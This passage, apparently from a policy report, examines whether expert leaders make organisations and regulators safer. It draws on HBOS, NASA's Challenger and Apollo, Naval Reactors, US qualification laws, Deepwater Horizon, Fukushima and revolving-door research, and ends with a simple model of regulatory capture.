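Leaders' lack of knowledge played a larger part in the collapse of HBOS, the British bank that Halifax and Bank of Scotland formed by merging in 2001. On 1 October 2008 it was close to being unable to pay its debts and asked the Bank of England for emergency lending. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, lists among the causes a board that "lacked sufficient experience and knowledge of banking". The regulators did consider the board capable, and titled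 one section "A capable Board but lacking experience and knowledge of banking".

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both Houses, had reached a harsher verdict in 2013. It estimated that losses in three divisions would have made HBOS insolvent regardless of its funding, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013). The blog Corporate Law and Governance quotes the commission's description of the board as "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose". In other words, the directors held meetings and received papers but didn't ask whether the lending made sense.

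The Irish Times' *MPs urge executive bans for HBOS failure* reports that the commission placed the main responsibility on three people. Dennis Stevenson, the chairman, was a business consultant. James Crosby, the first chief executive, was an actuary, who calculates insurance and pension risks. Andy Hornby, who succeeded him in 2006, had a Harvard MBA and had worked for the supermarket chain Asda. None of them had made a career of corporate lending, which produced the largest losses. Crosby's background was the closest, because actuaries are experts in risk.

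Peter Cummings, who ran the corporate division at HBOS, had worked at Bank of Scotland since leaving school. He knew corporate lending as well as anyone at the bank, but his division still lost about £25 billion, and the board lacked the experience to tell him to stop. Germany's state banks had a similar weakness, and inexperienced boards there were associated with heavy losses.

Paul Moore, HBOS's former head of regulatory risk, told MPs in 2009 that he had warned the board years earlier that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was dangerous. Crosby, the chief executive, had removed him from his job, and his replacement came from sales. HBOS hired the accountants KPMG to investigate, and they rejected Moore's allegations. At Challenger, the leaders would probably have acted on the warning if they had heard it. Crosby heard Moore's warning and disagreed with it, and it's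 uncertain whether a chief executive who knew more about lending would have acted on it.

### Naval Reactors

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on submarines and ships since the 1950s without a reactor accident of the kind that happened at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Admiral Hyman Rickover, an engineer, led the programme from 1949 to 1982. He personally interviewed applicants before they could serve as officers on a nuclear ship.

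When Rickover left, President Reagan signed an order to keep the arrangement going, and Congress later wrote it into law. The office, known as Naval Reactors, belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department. Its director must meet a strict *statutory qualification*, a legal requirement that the holder of a public post have certain experience or training. In this case, the director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The normal term is eight years, twice a president's. The director is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, sets and enforces the safety standards, controls the training of reactor operators, and can go straight to the energy secretary.

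After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators held up Naval Reactors as an example to the agency. Managers there expect to hear minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees with a proposal, they must look for objections themselves. On the Challenger call, by contrast, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed and took silence for agreement.

Supporters of expert leadership can fairly cite this case, but it is unusual in other ways. The Navy doesn't sell its reactors or race a competitor to release them. It has used broadly the same type of reactor for decades, so a director's early experience stays useful. Naval Reactors is also responsible for both design and safety enforcement, a combination many safety specialists would advise against. The civilian nuclear regulator reviews its designs but doesn't license its ships.

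Long tenure has drawbacks too. Rickover was 82 when he left, and his opponents accused him of suppressing designs he disliked. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built its submarines. Despite his safety record, the programme also had a disaster in 1963, when the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. It probably sank because a leak in its pipes led the reactor to shut down and the crew couldn't restart it in time.

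### Incentives and the power to stop

Incentives seem to explain more of these failures than people's degrees do. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Thiokol could earn up to 14% of its contract's value for cost savings and prompt delivery, but at most 1% for its safety record. Thiokol faced a large penalty for a major mission failure, but only after one occurred. NASA was also preparing to invite rival suppliers to bid as Thiokol's contract came up for renewal. Mason denied that cost had affected his decision, but the presidential commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

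The company put few resources into the O-ring problem before the accident, which fits its incentives. Its special team on the problem had five full-time engineers, out of 2,500 people at the company, and Boisjoly, a member of the team, complained that each purchase request had to pass through six to eight people. Boeing faced a comparable pressure. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to present MCAS as nothing new. Boeing would have had to honour that contract whether its chief executive had an engineering degree or an MBA.

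The other difference is whether a specialist could stop a decision. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol effectively had a veto, but its managers in Utah gave it up. Boisjoly had no vote and accepted that, telling the commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. At least two engineers at NASA's Marshall center also opposed a cold launch, but nobody raised their objections on the call.

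After a ring failed in another joint in 1985, Marshall also imposed a formal constraint that should have stopped further flights until engineers had dealt with the problem. Mulloy had the power to waive it and did so for six flights in a row, including Challenger's. NASA wanted a safe flight, but it had given this power to the person responsible for having the boosters ready on time, even though enforcing the constraint would delay his work.

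Safety decisions also depend on who has the burden of proof. Thiokol had never fired a full-size motor below 40°F. If the rule had been to launch only within the tested range, the lack of data would have been enough to stop the launch without a late-night argument. Once Lund believed that he had to prove the danger, the same lack of data counted in favour of launching. A leader's technical knowledge is most useful for noticing that the burden of proof has shifted in this way. Lund said that he should have noticed the shift, but did so only several days later.

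### Why accidents are poor evidence

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important warning easy to find. Thompson's August 1985 memo urging Thiokol to stop flying until it improved the joint looks decisive after the accident, but at the time it was one concern among many. McDonald told the commission that the booster had a "tremendous amount" of parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Also in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the joint in some detail and advised that it was safe to keep flying. According to the history of Marshall, the inquiries "tended to read history backwards" and ignored the favourable test results.

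Witnesses also have their reputations, and sometimes lawsuits, to think about. Thiokol's managers said Marshall had put unusual pressure on them, while Marshall's managers said they had only asked ordinary questions. Inquiries aren't good at establishing what tone of voice people used.

A more serious problem is that inquiries only cover accidents that happened. Investigators reported on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, but not on the rigs and power stations that came through similar conditions unharmed. Suppose engineers run 80 of an industry's 100 companies, managers run the other 20, and 5% of each group have a disaster. Four disasters will happen under engineers and one under a manager, so someone who reads the five reports might conclude that engineers are more dangerous, although the risk is identical. Aerospace companies appoint many engineers as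 leaders, so engineers will often be in charge when one of these companies fails.

The same difficulty applies in reverse to HBOS. Its directors knew too little about banking, but few outside directors at other listed banks had been managers in banking either, and most of those banks survived. The case of Naval Reactors is biased the other way, because people study it for its success. The Soviet navy's reactors also had an eminent expert behind them, the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov, but several of its submarines had fatal reactor accidents.

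The engineers on the Challenger call made the same mistake by focusing on the flights with damage and neglecting those without. The studies of German and Spanish banks are stronger evidence on this point because they included banks that came through the crisis in good shape.

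## Do public agencies do better under expert heads?

In the mid-2000s the US government graded more than 600 of its own programmes, including ordinary and successful ones as well as failures. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) used these grades and found that programmes run by career officials scored higher than those run by political appointees. The career officials' advantage seems to have come from knowing the agency and staying in the job, but the data can't show whether knowing the subject also helped.

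### Career officials and political appointees

The scores came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which George W. Bush's administration introduced. Officials from each agency and from the White House budget office answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. The answers produced a score out of 100, half of it based on the questions about results. Lewis matched the scores of 614 programmes to the careers of the 242 bureau chiefs responsible for them. About a quarter of the chiefs were career officials, and most of the others were Senate-confirmed presidential appointees.

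Programmes run by career officials averaged about 70 points, and those run by Senate-confirmed appointees about 64. The appointees managed bigger budgets, which may be harder, but after Lewis controlled for budget size and type of programme, appointees as a group still scored 5 to 6 points lower. That gap is modest, enough to move a very weak programme from the 5th percentile to the 10th.

Lewis then replaced the label "appointee" with details of each chief's career. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before running it scored 4 to 6 points higher, and about 71% of career chiefs had done so, compared with 25% of Senate-confirmed ones. Ten more months in the post also added 2 to 2.5 points, until the benefit ran out after seven to ten years. Career chiefs had been in the job for 38 months on average and Senate-confirmed appointees for 20. By a rough calculation from Lewis's estimates, these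 two differences account for about 2 points each, and together for most of the gap.

Management experience in business or elsewhere in government made no difference, and neither did a doctorate. But Lewis recorded only the level of a chief's degree, so a doctorate in an unrelated subject counted the same as one in the bureau's own field. An accountant and a biologist who had each spent fifteen years in a wildlife bureau would also look identical in his data, although the first is a professional manager and the second a technical expert. Lewis plausibly suggests that experience in the bureau may partly reflect specialised knowledge of its policies, but he couldn't test this.

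The direction of cause is also uncertain. Chiefs who do badly may leave early, and a troubled programme may drive people out. Lewis checked for this and found no sign that it distorted his results. However, when he compared bureaus within the same department, the effects of experience and tenure became smaller and less certain. The scores also partly reflect how well a bureau can describe its goals and document its progress, which is easier for someone who has been there for years. Political bias is less of a worry than it looks, because a White House that wanted to inflate scores would presumably have done so for its own appointees.

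The appointees had one strength. Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher on the part of the test about whether a programme had a clear purpose and a sensible design, though this didn't show up in the total score. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012), a follow-up covering 1,016 programmes, found lower scores under appointees who came from the president's campaign or party than under other appointees or career officials.

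Programmes under chiefs with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than the rest, twice the gap between career officials and appointees. Only 7% of the programmes had such a chief, and bureaus that Congress protects in this way probably differ in other respects, so I'd treat the size of the effect with caution. The result does fit the finding on tenure. None of CAISSI's three most recent heads has had time to learn how the organisation works.

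### Political heads and professional staff

State budget offices offer a less subjective test, because a forecast of next year's tax revenue can be checked against what the state collects. Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006), in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence*, studied forecasts by the executive branch in all 50 states from 1987 to 2002. The average forecast missed by about 7%. In most states the governor had a say in choosing the budget director, while in a few a department head made the choice alone. Some states hired budget staff on merit under civil service rules, and others let the director hire and fire them at will.

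The average error was 6.3% in states where the governor appointed the director and staff were hired on merit, compared with 7.5% in other states. It was even lower, at 4.4%, where a department head chose the director and staff had no civil service protection. But this arrangement was rare, so the 4.4% figure is based on few cases.

Krause and colleagues explain the advantage of mixed offices by how forecasters tend to err. People who owe their jobs to a governor lean towards high forecasts, which make room for tax cuts or new spending, while career forecasters lean towards low ones, because a shortfall causes more trouble than a surplus. When an office has both, each group has some chance of correcting the other's errors.

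The adjusted results support only part of this theory. The clearest finding was that when the governor appointed the director, merit hiring of staff cut the forecast error by about 4.5 percentage points. Among states that already had merit staff, Krause and colleagues found no reliable difference between directors picked by the governor and those chosen by a department head. So having a professional staff mattered more than how the director was chosen. The study did not identify which directors could have made a forecast themselves.

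### A lawyer at NASA

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, is the usual example of a manager who succeeded at the head of a technical agency. He was a lawyer who had been President Truman's budget director and then second in command at the State Department. When President Kennedy offered him NASA, Webb said the job needed someone who knew more about rockets and space. Kennedy replied that he wanted someone who understood policy. Webb had some related experience, having trained as a Marine pilot and been a vice president at Sperry Gyroscope, which made aircraft instruments, but he had never designed an aircraft or a spacecraft.

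Webb asked Hugh Dryden, a physicist who had led NASA's predecessor and knew its laboratories as well as anyone, to stay on as deputy administrator. Robert Seamans, an aeronautical engineer, acted as general manager and ran daily operations. Webb dealt with the president, Congress and the heads of the big contractors, while Dryden handled scientific questions and relations with other countries, including talks with Soviet scientists. The three discussed major decisions together. At its peak the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, most of them at contractors, so maintaining its funding and political support was a very large part of the job.

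In 1962 Webb had to settle a dispute between experts. NASA's engineers wanted to leave the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and send a small lander down from it. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and an electrical engineer, thought this was a mistake and argued about it in front of the president. Webb couldn't have worked out the answer himself. He backed his own staff, who had spent months comparing the options, and told the White House it would have to take responsibility if it overruled them. He was right to trust them, and it helped that they had already agreed among themselves.

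A leader who relies on deputies for technical judgement also relies on them to decide what to tell him. This caused trouble for Webb after January 1967, when a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. At a Senate hearing the following month, Walter Mondale asked about a severe review of North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. Samuel Phillips, the general who managed Apollo, had written it in late 1965. Webb didn't know about it because his subordinates had dealt with the company's problems without telling him, and Dryden had died a few weeks before Phillips finished. Reading the review might not have helped Webb prevent the fire, since it was mainly about delays, costs and poor workmanship.

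Nineteen years later, when Challenger was launched, NASA's acting head was William Graham, who had a doctorate in electrical engineering and had joined the agency about two months earlier. Webb had less subject knowledge than Graham but far more of the knowledge that Lewis measured. The engineers' warning never reached Graham, so we can't tell from Challenger what he would have done with it.

### What American law requires

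Congress can't choose the head of an agency, but it can set qualifications for the job by law. A well-known recent example followed Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Michael Brown, then the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), was a lawyer who had previously worked for a horse-breeders' association, and a Senate committee concluded that he had lacked the leadership skills the job needed. The next year Congress required every FEMA administrator to have "a demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security" and at least five years of executive experience.

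Lewis opens with Katrina, but Brown does not fit Lewis's findings well. By then he had been at FEMA for more than four years, first as its general counsel, and had led it for more than two, so he had both of the traits that went with higher programme scores. An agency that faces a major test only once a decade may need a head who already knows the subject, because learning on the job works best with regular practice.

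The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, shows in *Statutory Qualifications for Executive Branch Positions* that most of these laws are less demanding. It found that only a small share of the hundreds of executive posts in statute require any qualifications. The table gives the rules as of 2015, except for the FAA, where it gives the current U.S. Code text.

| Post | What the law asks for |
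|---|---|
| FAA administrator | Experience in organisational management and in a field directly related to aviation |
| FEMA administrator | Ability and knowledge in emergency management and homeland security; five years as an executive |
| National Transportation Safety Board | At least three members with technical standing and knowledge in fields such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering |
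| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | All five members respected experts in nuclear safety |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | US citizenship; no more than three of five members from one party |
| Fish and Wildlife Service director | Scientific education and experience in managing fisheries and wildlife |
| Commissioner of Internal Revenue | Demonstrated ability in management |

By law, every member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, can know nothing about reactors, while the official in charge of fish must have studied science and the head of the tax service must be a manager. These differences come more from each agency's history than from any theory of leadership.

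Congress has sometimes changed the qualifications it requires of agency leaders. Until 2004, the top health official at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had to be a doctor. Congress dropped the rule after a House committee complained that it shut out experienced health executives. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration used to need only experience related to aviation, but in May 2024 Congress added a requirement for management experience. It also required a seven-year gap between retiring from the armed forces and taking the job.

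Even specific qualification rules leave room for argument. In 2023 senators disputed whether Phil Washington, the chief executive of Denver's airport, had enough aviation experience to run the FAA, because he had spent most of his career in the army and in city transit. He withdrew. The Director of National Intelligence must have "extensive national security expertise". Spivak's *Executive "Expertise"?* describes how John Ratcliffe's nomination to that post reopened the debate about such rules. The Senate confirmed Ratcliffe, a congressman and former prosecutor, in 2020.

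### Can Congress limit the president's choice?

Under the Constitution, the president nominates senior officials and the Senate approves them. Congress can create the offices, and it has always taken this power to include setting qualifications for them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court remarked that Congress may do so as long as it doesn't narrow the field so far that it is effectively making the appointment. A 1916 law came close to that limit by creating an army legal post for someone aged 45 to 50 who had been a judge in the Philippines for ten years, had served two years as a captain and knew Spanish.

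Presidents have resisted legal qualifications for appointees. When Bush signed the FEMA law, he objected that it ruled out many of the people best qualified for the job, and said he would interpret it in line with his constitutional power to appoint. The Justice Department accepted some qualifications in 1871 and 1979, rejected some in 1989, and took a position in between in 1996. The Congressional Research Service thinks the weight of evidence and practice favours Congress's power to set qualifications, though the limit of that power is unclear. Its later guide, *The Appointments Clause*, quotes the principle that Congress may set "reasonable and relevant qualifications".

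Some lawyers disagree. Nachmany (2020) argues that for posts needing Senate confirmation, these clauses are only a non-binding statement of what an earlier Senate wanted, and that courts should refuse to remove someone who doesn't meet them. *All the President's Men*, a law review article on the founding period, points out that the court's remark in *Myers* was not necessary to its decision. Any qualification Congress set for the head of an AI agency would face the same doubts.

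In practice, presidents and senators settle disputes over qualifications politically. A 2002 law required the head of immigration enforcement to have five years' experience in law enforcement and five in management. When President George W. Bush nominated Julie Myers in 2005, several senators said she fell short. Bush appointed her anyway during a Senate recess, and she ran the agency for nearly two years before the Senate confirmed her. Presidents can also leave a post to a temporary head. David Richardson, a former Marine officer with no background in emergency management, ran FEMA for about six months in 2025 without being nominated.

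Congress can also pass a law to waive its own rule for one person. It did so for General George Marshall as defence secretary in 1950, and for retired officers at the FAA in 1989 and 1992. In 1997 it let Charlene Barshefsky become trade representative although she had once advised Canadian governments. The Congressional Research Service's examples all concern military status or past clients, and none involved waiving a requirement for expertise. That may be because a president can usually argue that a nominee's experience meets such a requirement, but can't dispute a nominee's military record.

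In 1965 Congress waived the rule that the FAA's administrator must be a civilian, which allowed a manager, General William McKee, to lead a technical agency. According to the FAA, he had been the only Air Force officer to reach four stars without an aeronautical rating, the qualification that pilots and navigators hold. He came from NASA, where he had worked on management under James Webb.

### The offshore drilling regulator

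On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. Its director, Elizabeth Birnbaum, was a lawyer who had held the post for less than a year, and she left within six weeks of the blowout.

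President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which reported in January 2011, criticised the whole Minerals Management Service (MMS) more than its latest director. At the report's launch, one speaker said that the regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and that the Interior Department lacked the expertise to enforce its own rules, according to E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011). *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), an excerpt reprinted on a blog for landowners, says that MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether anything leaks in. The crew on the Deepwater Horizon did run one, but misread it.

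MMS also had two conflicting jobs. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* explains that from its creation in 1982, the agency both policed safety and collected the government's income from offshore leases and royalties. Only income tax brought in more federal money. Three former directors told the commission that revenue had consistently come before safety. A petroleum engineer as director would have understood the wells better but would have faced the same pressure from Congress and the White House to keep revenue coming in. The commission wrote that MMS should not take all the blame.

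The commission's recommendations addressed both problems. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* lists an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, led by an expert, and rules at least as strict as Norway's. The commission itself was led more like Webb's NASA than like the agency it recommended. A former senator and a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency chaired it, and its seven members included an engineering dean and a marine scientist but nobody who had made a career in drilling.

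The Interior Department separated safety regulation from revenue collection by reorganising MMS in 2010 and 2011, which didn't depend on finding the right person. Finding an expert chief is harder, because most people who understand deepwater drilling learned it at an oil company or one of its contractors, and many could expect to go back.

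## Does expertise protect a regulator from capture or lead to it?

Many of the offshore platform inspectors at the Minerals Management Service's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had once worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, repeats a colleague's remark that the inspectors and the oil workers had grown up in the same towns, and that some had been friends all their lives. These inspectors probably understood the platforms better than any outsider could, but they may also have found it harder to write a damning report about one.

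*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. It can happen through bribes and promised jobs, but also without any dishonesty. In *information dependence*, the regulator knows only what the firms tell it, so it ends up deciding as they would like. In *cultural capture*, regulators share the firms' training and social circle and sincerely come to see things as the firms do. Expertise is the obvious remedy for information dependence. But where people can learn the subject only by working in the industry, hiring experts may also bring in the industry's outlook.

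### What the regulator didn't know at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and cut off its power, causing three reactors to melt down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 TEPCO had calculated that an offshore earthquake could cause a 15.7-metre wave there. It gave that figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

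Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, which interviewed more than a thousand people. It reported in 2012 that the regulators and the operators had in effect reversed roles, and that the regulators' lack of expertise had helped the industry to capture them. In the early 1990s, for example, when the authorities considered whether to require plants to withstand a long loss of power, they asked the operators to help explain why this was unnecessary. Many officials at NISA, the nuclear regulator, were civil servants who changed posts every few years, while the engineers they dealt with had spent their careers on reactors.

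Lack of knowledge wasn't the only problem. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and utilities gave jobs to retired ministry officials. In 2009 the earthquake researcher Yukinobu Okamura told one of NISA's expert panels that a huge tsunami had struck that coast in 869, and asked why TEPCO hadn't taken it into account. TEPCO's representative played down the tsunami, and NISA didn't press the company. A head who understood the geology might have done so, but only if he or she was also willing to upset the industry.

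The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had spent his career in the government's nuclear research institutes, and critics said he belonged to the "nuclear village", the close circle of companies, officials and academics that had allowed the accident to happen. But when he stepped down in 2017, only five of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted, partly because of lawsuits and local opposition but in large part because of the authority's stricter rules. Tanaka's inside knowledge of the industry doesn't seem to have made him lenient towards it.

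The new authority still needs people who know reactors, and it borrows some from companies. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), which campaigns against nuclear power, objects to this. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) points out that the number of staff on loan from the private sector has risen significantly since 2012, though they are still a small part of a workforce of 1,064. Government rules forbid them to work on anything that concerns their own company. But CNIC found that some came from regulated companies and their subcontractors, and that they worked in the departments that license plants as well as in research. A regulator embarrassed by its ignorance has good reason to borrow engineers, and the nuclear companies employ most of them.

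### How regulators come to think like the industry

Kwak, a law professor, wanted to explain why American financial regulators so often sided with banks in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. He thinks many of them honestly believed freer markets would make credit cheaper, and that this was a respectable view at the time. But he finds it suspicious that they so often settled contested questions in the industry's favour.

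He suggests that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, from people of higher status, and from people they know and will meet again. Experiments give some support to each idea. In one, people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In another, people made more generous offers to players labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz. These were games with small stakes, so they show that the tendencies exist but not how strongly they affect a bank regulator.

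Kwak illustrates what he means by identity with an anecdote from 2010, when staff from the new federal consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company. An executive mistook someone in the room for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they were from the company's regular bank regulator.

Kwak admits that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove in a particular case, because a regulator who agrees with a company may have weighed the arguments and decided the company was right. His claim is about a tendency, and the evidence for it in finance is mostly circumstantial.

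His account also implies that expertise can protect a regulator. He expects cultural capture to matter more when an issue is technical and the agency has few people to work on it, because officials who can't judge an argument fall back on judging the person who makes it. Some regulators couldn't follow the mathematics of the banks' risk models, but they knew that winners of the Nobel Prize in economics supported that kind of theory. More knowledge would have made them less dependent on their advisers' prestige. But he also expects cultural capture to be stronger where regulators resemble the industry's staff and have many friends among them, as experts from the industry often do.

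So the risk of capture comes more from sharing a career with people in the industry than from knowing the subject. Experts who learned it outside the industry may not have the same loyalties. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they care about the environment and so tend to identify with the people they protect.

### The scientists of the Atomic Energy Commission

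The US Atomic Energy Commission hardly depended on the companies it licensed for information. It owned the national laboratories where scientists had developed many of the first reactors, and it often knew more than those companies did. A 1954 law gave it the job of both encouraging a private nuclear industry and keeping that industry safe. From 1961 to 1971 its chairman was Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had helped discover plutonium.

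In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested a small model of the emergency system meant to flood an overheating reactor core with water. Most of the water escaped before it could reach the core. The commission issued interim rules and went on licensing reactors. In 1972 it held public hearings on the rules, where scientists from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts about them. Critics also obtained documents showing that some of the commission's safety staff shared those doubts. The commission tightened the rules at the end of 1973.

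Experts were on both sides of this dispute. People who had spent their careers developing nuclear power ran the commission's reactor programme and were confident that the technology was safe, while other specialists did the tests and noticed the problem. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, later said that he lost his job partly because he kept raising safety concerns.

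The economist James Schlesinger succeeded Seaborg in 1971. A few months later, he told an industry meeting that the commission's job was to serve the public interest and that companies should fight their own battles. An outsider may have found this easier to say than someone who had helped to create the field. But a court had just criticised the commission for neglecting its environmental duties, so any new chairman would have had good reason to change its tone.

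The commission had done so much to create the industry that "capture" isn't quite the right word. The law also required every chairman to promote nuclear power, just as the offshore drilling regulator was required to collect revenue. We therefore can't tell from this case how much the scientists' outlook mattered on its own. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

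### Where regulators go next

The *revolving door* is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Critics expect officials who want a job in the industry to go easy on it. Defenders reply that companies hire former regulators for their knowledge, and that ambitious officials can best show their knowledge by doing their job well, which may mean being tough. Researchers have found evidence for both views.

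Emery and Faccio (2021) did the broadest study, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. They searched the careers of 1.9 million people who held top positions at about 373,000 companies between 2002 and 2018 for earlier work at 258 US government agencies. A third of the publicly listed companies had at least one former official in a top position. Emery and Faccio then looked at what happened around the time a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past three years.

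Emery and Faccio found no sign that, on average, agencies fined officials' future employers less often before the officials moved. Less frequent fines would have suggested that the officials were doing favours. Companies tended to hire from an agency when it was fining them unusually often, presumably because they needed help. After the hire, they won government contracts more often, but the government renegotiated those contracts less often than the companies' earlier ones, so it doesn't seem to have been rewarding bad suppliers.

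The exception was around presidential elections, when senior appointees can expect to lose their jobs. Fines were unusually rare and contracts unusually common before moves that followed an election, which fits the critics' view. Emery and Faccio also warn that many of the officials in their data may have had too little power to do a company favours, which would make favours hard to detect in the averages. The study covers only top corporate jobs, so it would miss a tester or inspector who moved to an ordinary technical post.

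A study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, also mostly supports the revolving door. In 2015 deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal traced the careers of 336 of these lawyers, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the prospect of a job at a private law firm was associated with tougher enforcement, though they found evidence of the opposite in some groups of cases.

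Patent examiners, by contrast, granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018). The effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. These patents later received fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications. Examiners often have the opportunity to favor a potential employer, since nearly 30% of patent applications come from firms that have hired at least one former examiner, according to Emery and Faccio.

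The difference probably comes from who hires and who can see the work. An SEC lawyer's cases are public, and a law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how to win them. The firm usually isn't the defendant, so the lawyer can impress it by being tough on another firm's client. A patent examiner decides many cases that few outsiders will read, and the applicant or its lawyers may be the future employer. Refusing a patent might show competence, but it also hurts that employer.

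In one study, credit-rating analysts had incentives both to be accurate and to favour possible future employers. Kempf followed 245 analysts at Moody's, a company that rates how likely borrowers are to repay. As Emery and Faccio summarise her results, investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, but analysts who had been lenient towards a particular bank were more likely to get a job there.

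Rules can change these incentives. Tenekedjieva studied American state insurance commissioners, 38% of whom moved to the insurance industry after their terms ended between 2000 and 2018. Those who moved had been more lenient in overseeing insurers' finances before they left, and laws that restricted such moves led to stricter oversight. This study is more relevant to the choice of leaders than most of the research because the commissioners ran their agencies.

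Shive and Forster's 2017 study covered 994 listed financial firms, 31% of which had a former regulator on the board or in senior management. Firms became less risky after hiring a former regulator, partly because they did more to manage their risks. This benefits the public, and the study is often cited in favour of the revolving door, but it doesn't show whether the regulators had been strict with the firms before joining them.

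Research on regulators who come *from* the industry is older and more contradictory. In 1979 Gormley found that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, was more likely to decide in the broadcasters' favour when former broadcasters sat on it. In 1986 Cohen extended the analysis to commissioners' later careers. According to Emery and Faccio, he found that a background in broadcasting hardly affected commissioners' votes, and that commissioners whom the industry later hired had supported it less than the others had. Other summaries of Cohen's results differ, so his results shouldn't carry much weight.

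The comparison may also have become harder to repeat. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, looked at seven commissioners who had left the FCC since the early 2000s and found that they had gone on to board seats and senior corporate advisory work. If nearly every commissioner ends up with such a job, having one no longer distinguishes the friendly commissioners from the strict ones.

Studies of votes may also miss industry influence on a regulator's agenda. Popiel (2020) examined what FCC commissioners talked about in public and, according to NewsLab's summary, found that a revolving-door background affected which topics they raised, and therefore the agency's agenda. Studying topics fits Kwak's idea better than testing for favours does. A commissioner from the industry may vote fairly on every question that comes up, but give little thought to questions that nobody at their old firm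 worried about.

### A simple model of the trade-off

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which in practice belongs to whoever has the information. An agency head who doesn't understand a proposal will probably approve it, even with the legal right to reject it. The calculation below is a heavily simplified version of their idea.

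A company makes a proposal to the regulator. On a scale where 1 is the best decision for the public, accepting the proposal is worth α. The head of the agency learns the facts with probability E. Having learned them, the head acts on them against the company with probability c, and the public gets the full 1. In every other case the head accepts the proposal. The head therefore intervenes with probability E × c, and the average result is:

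(E × c) × 1 + (1 − E × c) × α = α + E × c × (1 − α)

Suppose α is 0.6. A generalist who learns the facts one time in five and always acts on them gets a result of 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.68. An industry insider who learns the facts three times in five but acts on them only a third of the time gets the same result, since 0.6 + 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.4 is also 0.68.

| Head of the agency | E | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
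| Generalist | 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Industry insider | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.68 |
| Generalist with better technical staff | 0.4 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Insider under strict conflict-of-interest rules | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.76 |
| Insider who hardly ever acts | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Expert from outside the industry | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

With these numbers, the insider is the better choice if they act on more than a third of the problems they find. The value of α affects how much the choice matters, but not which head is better. If companies' proposals are already worth 0.9 to the public, even a perfect regulator can add only 0.1.

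Generalist and insider heads also need different kinds of help. Raising E by 0.1, for example by hiring more testers, adds 0.04 to the generalist's result but only about 0.013 to the insider's, because the insider ignores most of what the testers find. Conflict-of-interest rules do not improve this generalist's result, because the generalist already acts on every finding.

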